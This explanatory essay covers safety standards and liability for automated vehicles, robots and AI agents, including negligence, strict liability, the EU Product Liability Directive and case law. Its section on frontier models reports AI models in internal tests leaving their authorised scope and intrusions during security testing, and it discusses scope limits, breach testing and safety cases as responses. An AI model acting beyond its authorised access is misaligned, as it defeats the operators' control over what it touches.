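Most conduct is harder to express as a formula than following distance is, so lawmakers often describe a person whose conduct the system must match. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 both use the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Changing Lanes calls this the dominant standard for automated vehicles and criticises it because human drivers are a poor model. More than 40,000 people died on US roads in 2023.

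The criticism is partly unfair, since many of those deaths involved drivers who were not careful or competent at the time because they were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. But it does show that "drive as safely as a careful and competent human" is ambiguous. It can require a result, having no more accidents than such a driver would, or conduct, doing what such a driver would do in the same situation. A car with very fast reactions might meet the first requirement while taking risks that a careful person would avoid.

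The robotaxi company Waymo compares its system with an imaginary driver who is always attentive and never tired. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* contrasts this with Koopman's view that the imaginary driver should also adjust to the circumstances, and applies both standards to a crash in Santa Monica during a chaotic school drop-off. On Koopman's view, whether the car was cautious enough for such a place matters more than its reaction time.

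In a hypothetical case, a child steps out from behind a parked car 8 m ahead, and each vehicle can brake at 8 m/s².

| Driver | Speed | Reaction time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car | 10 m/s | 0.5 s | Hits the child at about 7 m/s |
| Attentive human | 10 m/s | 1 s | Hits the child at 10 m/s |
| Careful human | 5 m/s | 1 s | Stops after about 6.6 m |

The automated car does better than the attentive human but much worse than the careful one, who reacts no faster but slows down on seeing the school. If the test begins when the child appears, the car passes. Under the evidence standard, the test should begin earlier, when the car had evidence that children were nearby and could still adjust its speed. This stricter comparison is more open to dispute, because engineers can measure reaction time but may disagree about how slowly a careful person would drive past a school.

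### Limits, and noticing when they apply

A limit avoids much of this argument. To check whether a robot crossed a panel within five metres of a person, an inspector doesn't need to work out what a competent robot would have believed. Limits are most useful where a mistake would be severe, or where the developer has reason to distrust the system's estimates.

The system still has to detect that the limit applies. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain. On an airliner, the pilot is supposed to stay within those conditions, for example by avoiding dangerous weather. The test car in Tempe relied on a safety driver, who was watching television. Koopman and Widen point out that an automated car without a driver has to enforce the limit itself.

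Learned systems can fail to recognise the situations a limit covers. If few of the people in the training images wore yellow, a car may not recognise someone in yellow clothing as a construction worker, or even as a person. A rule about obeying construction workers then has no effect, because the car has not detected one. Robotaxis have driven through the tape around emergency scenes, and one drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. Testing a limit therefore requires unfamiliar versions of the forbidden situation as well as obvious ones.

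The system also needs something safe to do when it is outside its limits. If a car meets a sudden downpour on the motorway, it is too late to refuse the journey, and stopping may be more dangerous than driving on slowly. Even a sensible limit can cause harm in an unusual case. Drivers sometimes have to cross a solid line to let an ambulance through, and a car that never does so may block it. As the developer adds exceptions for such cases, the limit becomes more like a conduct requirement, which again needs judgement.

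### Why guaranteed learning is dangerous

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, under fairly mild assumptions, guaranteeing that a system will eventually behave as well as possible in any environment leads to disaster. A regulator might otherwise prefer to require this kind of learning, since any list of rules will be incomplete, and might accept a few early mistakes in return.

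The agent acts in a series of steps, receiving an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward gets ever closer to the best it could achieve from its current position. This must hold in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, including some very strange ones. The standard is undemanding in one respect, because it ignores damage already done. For example, a robot lying at the bottom of a stairwell counts as optimal if nothing it could do would increase its expected reward.

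The main assumption is that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action keeps the agent's reward close to the maximum forever. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that the agent no longer gets recurring chances to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or becomes so restricted that it can't, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation.

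The proof depends on such an agent having to keep trying everything. Suppose a robot has driven off the edge of a loading dock ten times and gained nothing from it. Its experience fits the real world, but it also fits a world in which the eleventh fall brings the maximum reward forever. That world is absurd, but a program could describe it, so the guarantee covers it. If the robot never drove off the dock again, it would miss the best possible reward in that world, and the guarantee would be false. The robot therefore has to try again, and the same argument applies after every later fall.

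If each fall has at least a chance ε of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving *n* falls is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 1%, this bound is 37% after 100 falls and 0.7% after 500, and it approaches zero as the falls continue. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and wisely never tried, so he could never find out.

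The theorem doesn't establish how soon the disaster will come, and it doesn't apply to every system that learns. A weaker version covers agents that become optimal only on average over time. A designer can avoid both results by ruling out the strange worlds beforehand or by giving up the guarantee of optimality. AIXI, the ideal agent with unlimited computing power, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring when exploring no longer seems worth the risk.

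Cohen and colleagues show how this can happen with a choice between two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that the date never comes. Trying the uncertain action once at the start is worthwhile, because there is a 25% chance that it already gives 1. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that it will ever give 1 falls to about 1%. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the safe action, so the agent stops trying.

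The agent may be wrong to stop, since the higher payment could begin the next day. But its decision is good given its evidence, and an agent that must be right in the end is not free to stop. In this case, requiring the best eventual result is more dangerous than requiring the agent to act reasonably.

Cohen and colleagues list several ways to explore more safely. A designer can make the agent give extra weight to bad results, let it make its mistakes in a simulator, or have it copy an expert. She can also restrict the agent's actions, for example to those that will probably let it return to where it was. This would rule out the warehouse robot driving off the dock, because it could not climb back up.

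They propose an idealised agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. It is more likely to let a mentor choose the action when it expects to learn a lot from exploring, and the chance that it does so falls to zero over time. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor if it gives little weight to the very distant future and the mentor's way of acting is among the possibilities it considers. In a simple simulated environment with a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the agents that explore for themselves.

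The guarantee is more modest because it is relative to the mentor's behaviour, not the best possible behaviour. It also depends on choosing a mentor who can be trusted not to cause a disaster. Letting a person veto dangerous actions would interfere less with the robot, and Cohen and colleagues prefer this when the person can recognise the danger, but they doubt that this will always be possible. An experienced warehouse driver may stay safe by never taking a certain complicated route, yet be unable to say that the route is dangerous.

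### Requirements for frontier models

Developers of the most capable AI models need all three kinds of requirement, often for the same behaviour. In September 2026, Reuters carried a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

An authorised scope is a limit, which might list the computers and accounts an agent may use and forbid all others. Whether a model *reliably* stays within that scope is a question about results, so a tester has to count breaches over many runs. To show with 95% confidence that a model oversteps in fewer than one run in 1,000, she would need about 3,000 independent runs with no breaches. The result would apply only to tasks like the ones she tested.

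A conduct requirement covers the cases where the boundary is unclear. A list of permitted machines would have helped in the security tests that led to the intrusions Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. So would a rule that an agent must stop and ask when it finds that it was told something false about its surroundings, such as that it has no internet access.

A developer can bring these requirements together in a safety case, which Koopman and Widen define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets all its safety constraints. For an agent like this, the developer would have to state the scope, how often the model left it in tests, what the model does when it is unsure, and what stops it if it goes ahead anyway. The last part matters because a model that leaves its scope once in 1,000 runs will do so about 1,000 times in a million. Separate software that blocks connections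 to every machine outside the scope provides a limit that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, as long as somebody has checked that the block works.

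## Liability: carelessness, defective products and strict liability

A robot can meet every safety requirement and still injure someone, and a court may then have to decide who pays. Someone can be liable without deserving blame, because liability can be based on fault, on a defect or on neither.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

Negligence is carelessness that causes harm, and it is the closest thing in law to the evidence standard. The best-known test for it comes from the American judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the man who looked after it was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm without it, *P*, and the size of the loss, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

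*B* < *P* × *L*

The rule for photographing floor panels applied this formula. Taking a photograph had a burden of 1, so skipping it was careless after 20 safe crossings, when *P* × *L* was about 24, but reasonable after 2,000, when *P* × *L* was only 0.25.

*P* has to be the probability that a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand. In hindsight it is always 1, so any precaution that costs less than the injury would seem required. Jurors know about the injury before they estimate *P*, so the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey measured is a danger in every negligence trial.

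A person who does their best can still be negligent. In the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire, and it did. He argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgement, but the court held him to the caution of an ordinary prudent person. The court's test is like judging a robot by what a competent system would have done with the same evidence.

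Liability for negligence also depends on the outcome, because nobody can claim compensation without an injury. If a robot recklessly crosses a sagging panel but causes no injury, its owner owes no compensation.

### Whose conduct the court examines

A robot has no money and no legal duties, so courts apply the formula to people. Suppose a floor scanner would cost the developer $3,000 a year for each robot. A robot makes 50,000 crossings a year, and the developer's records from all its customers show that one crossing in two million ends in a collapse that injures somebody, at an average cost of $200,000. The expected harm per robot is then

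50,000 ÷ 2,000,000 × $200,000 = $5,000 a year.

A scanner that detects 80% of weak panels would prevent $4,000 of this, so leaving it out is careless. One that detects only half would prevent $2,500, so the developer could reasonably leave it out.

The robot's decision to cross may still be reasonable, because each crossing carries an expected harm of only 10 cents and a robot without a scanner may have no better option. The developer can therefore be careless even though the robot reasoned well. Conversely, a developer may design and test a robot with great care, and it may still drive onto a sagging panel. Under ordinary negligence law, the victim then has no claim against the developer, even though the crossing was plainly unreasonable.

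As people get used to a new technology, courts usually develop a sense of what reasonable care with it looks like. This may take longer for operators of learning systems, because the systems' mistakes are irregular. A supervisor who approves 1,000 routes a week can't take special care over a dangerous one if she can't tell which it is. She can only keep people out of the aisles, or stop using the system if its overall record is bad.

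Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, thinks that courts can protect victims without replacing the existing liability rules. His title adapts *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", a doctrine that lets a court infer carelessness from the accident. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. He could not show how it had happened, but the court held that barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. Casey wants to make fault easier to find by letting the robot "speak for itself".

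His approach should work well where a robot keeps detailed logs. An accident alone is weaker evidence of carelessness when it involves a learning system than when it involves a barrel, because a system with insufficient knowledge will make some errors even if everyone is careful.

### The reasonable computer and the reasonable algorithm

Other scholars have proposed testing the machine's own conduct. The law professor Ryan Abbott proposes one version in *The Reasonable Computer*, which Dean (2017) quoted shortly before it appeared. Abbott begins by noting that people who injure others usually have to pay only if they acted unreasonably, while the maker of a machine that causes the same injury may have to pay under stricter rules.

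In *Reasonable Robots*, Abbott (2020) expects AI to become substantially safer than people and wants the law to encourage its use. Under his proposal, a manufacturer that can show its machine is safer than a reasonable person would be liable only for negligence. The court would examine what the machine did and ignore how the company designed it. If the machine acted unreasonably, its supplier would pay.

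He illustrates his worry with a hypothetical warehouse whose human forklift drivers injure ten people a year, six of them through carelessness. Robots doing the same work would injure seven, two through unreasonable decisions. The robots' maker would raise its prices to cover any compensation it paid.

| Rule | Injuries the firm pays for with drivers | Injuries the firm pays for with robots | Robot victims left unpaid |
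|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence for drivers, strict liability for robots | 6 of 10 | 7 of 7 | 0 |
| Negligence for both | 6 of 10 | 2 of 7 | 5 |
| Strict liability for both | 10 of 10 | 7 of 7 | 0 |

If other costs are equal, the firm in the top row keeps its drivers, and three more people get hurt than if it used robots. Abbott's rule, in the middle row, removes this incentive, but it leaves five injured people without compensation, compared with four with human drivers. Under the rule in the bottom row, the firm also has a reason to choose robots, and everyone injured is compensated. So the unequal treatment of drivers and robots discourages automation, and a legislature could end that inequality by making the rule for drivers stricter.

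Karni Chagal-Feferkorn, in *The Reasonable Algorithm* (2018), is also concerned about unequal treatment. One of her examples is a patient misdiagnosed by a doctor or by a medical algorithm. The mistake and the harm may be identical, yet the law treats the algorithm as a mere tool and applies different rules. Her follow-up article, *How Can I Tell If My Algorithm Was Reasonable?*, proposes a concrete standard that allows for the differences between human and algorithmic decisions. She hopes to serve the aims of injury law without discouraging useful technology.

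Chagal-Feferkorn (2019), in *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?*, looks for a better way to decide which systems would qualify for a separate standard than autonomy, a word with several meanings. She goes through the stages of a decision, such as gathering information, analysing it and choosing an action, and asks whether the reasons for product liability apply. On this approach, a camera that only photographs the panels would presumably stay a product, while the case for a separate standard is stronger for a robot that also interprets the photograph and picks a route.

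Testing whether an algorithm acted reasonably is distinct from testing whether its programmer did, because the two tests can give different results. The careful developer whose robot drives onto a sagging panel would have to pay under the machine test but not under ordinary negligence. The more difficult question is what to compare the machine with. A robot might perform better than the average forklift driver and still make a mistake that every other robot on the market avoids. A court that compared it only with people would excuse that mistake.

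*Just Strict Liability* raises a moral objection. It treats injury law as a way for members of a community to hold one another to their duties of care. On this view, someone who replaces a person with a machine that cannot perceive or act as a human would has given up caring for others in the full sense. Using the machine can therefore wrong the people it injures even if the decision to use it was reasonable, and they should be compensated under strict liability.

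This argument depends on the idea that people owe each other human attention, which is doubtful in a warehouse. A worker would probably prefer a robot that injures fewer people to a driver who notices her. But the case for compensation doesn't depend on that idea. The firm gains from the crossings and the worker doesn't, so it seems unfair to leave her uncompensated when one goes wrong.

### Defective products and strict liability

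Product liability focuses on how safe the product was rather than on what people or machines did. American law distinguishes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a bad weld in a panel. A design defect affects every unit, and a warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger.

A maker is liable for a manufacturing defect even if no inspection could have found it. The rule for design defects is less strict. Many American courts require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which means comparing the cost of that design with the injuries it would prevent, as in a carelessness case. So product liability is not simply the outcome standard, because a product can injure someone without being defective, as when a sharp kitchen knife cuts someone.

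A robot can reason well and still be defective. The robot with the 2,000 forged crossings would be defective if a court found that it should not have accepted a log from an unknown source. The court would be criticising the product the developer sold and would not have to assess the robot's reasoning.

Full strict liability requires no defect. In many American states, a company that blasts rock with explosives must pay for the damage however carefully it worked. The victim only has to prove that the blasting caused her loss. If a legislature imposed the same rule on firms that operate robots, as it could, the worker would not have to investigate what information the robot had.

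### Shavell on how much risky activity people choose

If courts judge carefulness accurately, firms are no more careful under strict liability than under a negligence rule. A strictly liable firm bears the expected cost of injuries, so it takes every precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the expected injury cost it prevents, *P* × *L*. Under a negligence rule, a firm takes the same precautions to avoid being found negligent.

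The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that a negligence rule controls how carefully people act but not how much they do. Someone who takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so she has no financial reason to do less of a risky activity.

Suppose a warehouse firm has room for up to four robots. Each costs 5 a day to run carefully, and even then causes expected injuries costing 40 a day. Each extra robot is less useful than the last.

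| Robots | Benefit to the firm | Cost of care | Expected injuries | Firm's gain under negligence | Firm's gain under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 40 | 95 | 55 |
| 2 | 160 | 10 | 80 | 150 | 70 |
| 3 | 190 | 15 | 120 | 175 | 55 |
| 4 | 200 | 20 | 160 | 180 | 20 |

The firm runs four robots under negligence, because it doesn't pay for the injuries, and two under strict liability. The right-hand column also shows the overall gain, counting everyone's losses, and it is highest at two robots. A court could in principle find the firm careless for running the fourth robot, which adds a benefit of 10 and expected injuries of 40. But courts seldom ask whether a careful driver needed to make the journey, and they would need a lot of information about the firm's business to decide whether it needed the fourth robot.

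Shavell's argument applies especially to reasonable errors, because under a negligence rule whoever causes them pays no damages, and a developer can run a million copies of one system. But he also noted a weakness of strict liability. Workers who expect full compensation have less reason to stay out of the robots' aisles, and even a rule that penalises careless victims doesn't limit how often careful workers walk there.

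The counter-argument is that strict liability may hold back innovation. Suppose the firm needs four vehicles and uses forklifts for any that are not robots. Each forklift causes expected injuries of 60 a day. If the firm pays for robot injuries but not for those that careful forklift drivers cause, it may run two robots and two forklifts. Expected injuries would then be 200 a day, compared with 160 for four robots. A pioneering company may also have to pay for early accidents that its competitors learn from for free.

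The forklift example supports treating old and new technology alike, which strict liability for both would also achieve. The point about competitors is harder to answer, since the pioneer's accidents do benefit others. But a government could subsidise research or safety testing directly, rather than adopt a negligence rule under which injured workers would in effect provide the subsidy.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

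The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 is the most developed set of rules for defective software. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December in the original text. The 1985 directive still applies to earlier products.

Software, including AI that customers use over the internet, counts as a product under the Directive. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The damage can be an injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, or the loss of private property or data. The warehouse firm could not use these rules to claim for its broken pallets, because only natural persons can claim, and they cannot claim for property used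 exclusively for work.

#### Products that keep learning

Under Article 7 of the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A product is not defective just because a better one exists, so the worker could not win only by showing that a rival's robot has a floor scanner.

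The Directive's recitals, which guide courts in interpreting the articles, go further. In recital 32, EU lawmakers write that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Taken literally, this would make developers pay for any harm caused by behaviour a robot learned, whether or not that behaviour was reasonable.

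A narrower reading fits the articles better. Article 10 still requires proof of a defect, so recital 32 probably means only that a maker can't escape liability by pointing out that nobody programmed the behaviour. Suppose the robot stopped slowing down for panels after 20 quiet crossings. The court would ask whether people are entitled to expect a robot that doesn't drop a precaution so quickly. If they are, the way the robot learns is a defect, and the developer is liable even though the robot learned as designed.

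Under recital 40 of the Directive, an AI system's continuous learning may also substantially modify the product, and the law then treats the product as entering the market when the change happens. Unless safety law sets its own threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee and also increases or changes the danger. If the warehouse firm makes such a change by retraining the robot outside the developer's control, the firm can become liable as a manufacturer.

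#### Evidence and presumptions

To prove a defect in a learning system, the worker could need the same logs and reruns that an investigator needs to judge a decision. Article 9 of the Directive helps her obtain them. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. This can include documents the company has to compile specially.

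Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Recital 46 gives the example of such a malfunction as a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. The recital also treats the absence of legally required logging as a breach of a safety rule.

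A further presumption applies when the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. The worker then needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. She would not have to explain how the AI works. If an expert reran the robot's model and found that it ignored nearly every version of a maintenance notice, that could be good evidence for her, even if nobody knew why.

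The company can rebut all these presumptions, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns manufacturers that they might greatly weaken the principle that the claimant must prove her case. That seems right for AI, where the technical difficulty is nearly always present. However, Article 9 leaves a gap that favours companies, because it covers evidence at the company's disposal, and a company that lawfully deleted its logs after 30 days no longer has them. The worker may then have to rely on the presumption for difficult cases.

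#### Defences and unknowable risks

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability under Article 11 of the Directive by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. This defence isn't available if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates, or from the lack of a safety update that was within its control to supply. A developer that can still send updates to the robot generally keeps control of it, so it can't use this defence for faulty behaviour the robot learned after going on the market.

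The maker can also avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This resembles the evidence standard but is far more demanding, because in recital 52 the European Union's lawmakers measure the maker against the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the company itself knew. The relevant period also lasts as long as the maker controls the product. A developer that fine-tuned a model on flawed code in 2024 and still controls it today would have to take into account the experiments on emergent misalignment published since then.

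A German case under the old directive suggests that not every unpredictable error by a learning system qualifies for this defence. In 1995, the Federal Court of Justice considered a mineral water bottle that had burst and injured a child, apparently because of a tiny crack. The court held that the defence would fail even if the crack was undetectable, because manufacturers already knew that reusable bottles could have such cracks. Developers likewise know that learning systems sometimes learn the wrong thing from experience. If courts follow the same reasoning, a developer will need to show that the kind of defect was undiscoverable, rather than just that the particular accident was unpredictable.

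Under Article 13, the maker owes the victim full compensation even if a third party also contributed to the harm. The court may reduce it only if the victim, or someone the victim is responsible for, was also at fault. A developer whose robot was defective because it accepted forged logs would have to pay the worker in full and could then try to recover money from the forger under national law.

#### How many states have adopted it

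Member states had until 9 December 2026 to transpose the Directive into national law. At least four of the 27 had done so by early December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as complete in August, and A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its law on 27 October. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia in early November, but Reed Smith gives the Lithuanian act's number and adoption date.

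Other countries were well behind. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no published draft in Ireland. The same day, Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), a post on his small-business blog, reported that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, an injured person may have to rely on the old national law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

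National laws also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence for undiscoverable defects, so developers there will carry that risk. Germany keeps the defence except for genetic engineering products. A&O Shearman explains that German courts can also order third parties to disclose evidence, which could help the worker if a separate company hosts the robot's language model and holds the logs. But the court would not presume a defect if that company failed to disclose them.

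The Directive doesn't help someone who wants to sue a careless operator. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, with rules on disclosure and a presumption linking the defendant's fault to the AI's output. According to Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. Each country's law therefore still governs claims based on fault.

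### The United States: AB 316 and Benavides v. Tesla

American states set most of their own rules on liability for injuries. Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

This stops defendants from using the responsibility gap as a legal excuse, but it doesn't make anyone strictly liable. The victim still has to prove negligence, a defect or another ground for her claim. The defendant can argue that something else caused the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it or that another person shares the fault. A developer could not argue in a Californian court that the robot chose to cross on its own, but could present its testing records to show that it had been careful.

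In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury divided fault between a driver and Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, done too little to keep them attentive and exaggerated what the system could do.

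In August 2025, the jury set compensation at $129 million and assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The claims concerned the product's design and warnings, and the punitive damages depended on Tesla's own conduct, so the jury could reach this result without deciding whether Autopilot had made good use of its evidence that evening. Another jury could decide a similar case differently, and a driver who must supervise the system is in a different position from a passenger in a driverless car.

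The division of fault would matter less under the EU Directive. If a court found the car defective, Tesla would owe the victims all of their compensation and could then try to recover the driver's share from the driver. In Florida, if a careless driver has no money, the victim may lose that driver's share.

### Chatbots and AI agents

Courts have decided few cases about AI agents that act by themselves. Most existing decisions concern companies that relied on software to talk to people or make choices for them.

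In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the customer about C$800, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal applied the evidence standard to the company and did not need to decide whether the chatbot had answered reasonably.

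In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal judge ruled in 2024 that a company supplying software to screen job applicants could count as an agent of the employers who used it, because they had allegedly delegated to the company part of the decision about whom to reject. The ruling let the discrimination claims proceed without deciding whether they were true.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over a chatbot app after her son's suicide. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims about the app's design to go ahead, but distinguished the design from the ideas the app's characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

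### Britain's insurer-pays rule

Britain has a simpler rule for cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a public road, its insurer must compensate the injured person. She doesn't have to prove carelessness or a defect in the vehicle. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer.

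The insurer can obtain logs and pay experts much more easily than an injured pedestrian can, and it can wait years for the result. Premiums should also rise for vehicles with bad records, which gives firms some of the incentive Shavell wanted. Payments can fall, however, if the victim was partly to blame, and a person in charge of the vehicle gets nothing if the accident was wholly due to her carelessness in letting it drive itself when that was inappropriate.

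The position of software is less settled elsewhere in British law. On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products under the country's strict liability rules. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the consultation is open until 14 January 2027 and that a final report should follow in late 2027. Eversheds Sutherland note that Northern Ireland has to adopt the EU Directive in any case.

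### Who pays for the warehouse robot

Suppose the injured worker drives for a delivery company and was visiting the warehouse. If she had worked for the warehouse firm, workers' compensation in most American states would have covered her medical bills and part of her wages regardless of fault. In exchange, she usually could not have sued her employer, though she could still have sued the robot's developer.

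The table applies each rule to three versions of the robot and covers only claims about the robot and the people who dealt with it. For the British rule, the robot is assumed to be an authorised automated vehicle carrying stock along a public street when a metal plate over a trench gives way.

| Rule | 20 crossings, skips the photograph | 2,000 real crossings | 2,000 forged crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
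| Ordinary negligence | Developer, if reasonable testing would have revealed the problem | Nobody, if the people involved were careful | Forger, and anyone who carelessly made forgery easy |
| Reasonable-algorithm test | Developer | Nobody | Forger |
| EU Directive | Developer | Developer, only if the robot lacked the safety people could expect | Developer, if the robot should have rejected the log |
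| California | Developer, for negligence or a defective design | Developer, only if the design was defective | Forger, and the developer if the design was defective |
| Strict liability for operators | Warehouse firm | Warehouse firm | Warehouse firm |
| British insurer rule | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |

The forger is liable in every legal system for deliberately causing the injury, but may have disappeared or have no money. The worker then has to find a company that is also liable. Under the reasonable-algorithm test she might not find one, because the robot acted reasonably given the log it had.

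In the case with 2,000 real crossings, the worker's best claim may concern the floor panel rather than the robot. A panel that collapses under an ordinary load looks much like the exploding bottle, so under the EU Directive a court would probably presume it was defective. The panel's maker would have to pay even if it could not have found the flaw in that particular panel. American law on manufacturing defects leads to the same result. If the panel had been sound when sold but had since rotted under a leak that the warehouse firm ignored, the firm would be liable for negligence.

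She goes uncompensated under the negligence and product rules only if the robot and the panel both met the required standard and nobody was careless. The next victim would have a stronger case, because after one collapse the warehouse firm knows that panels from that shipment can fail. If it keeps sending robots across them while people work nearby, it will struggle to show that it took reasonable care.
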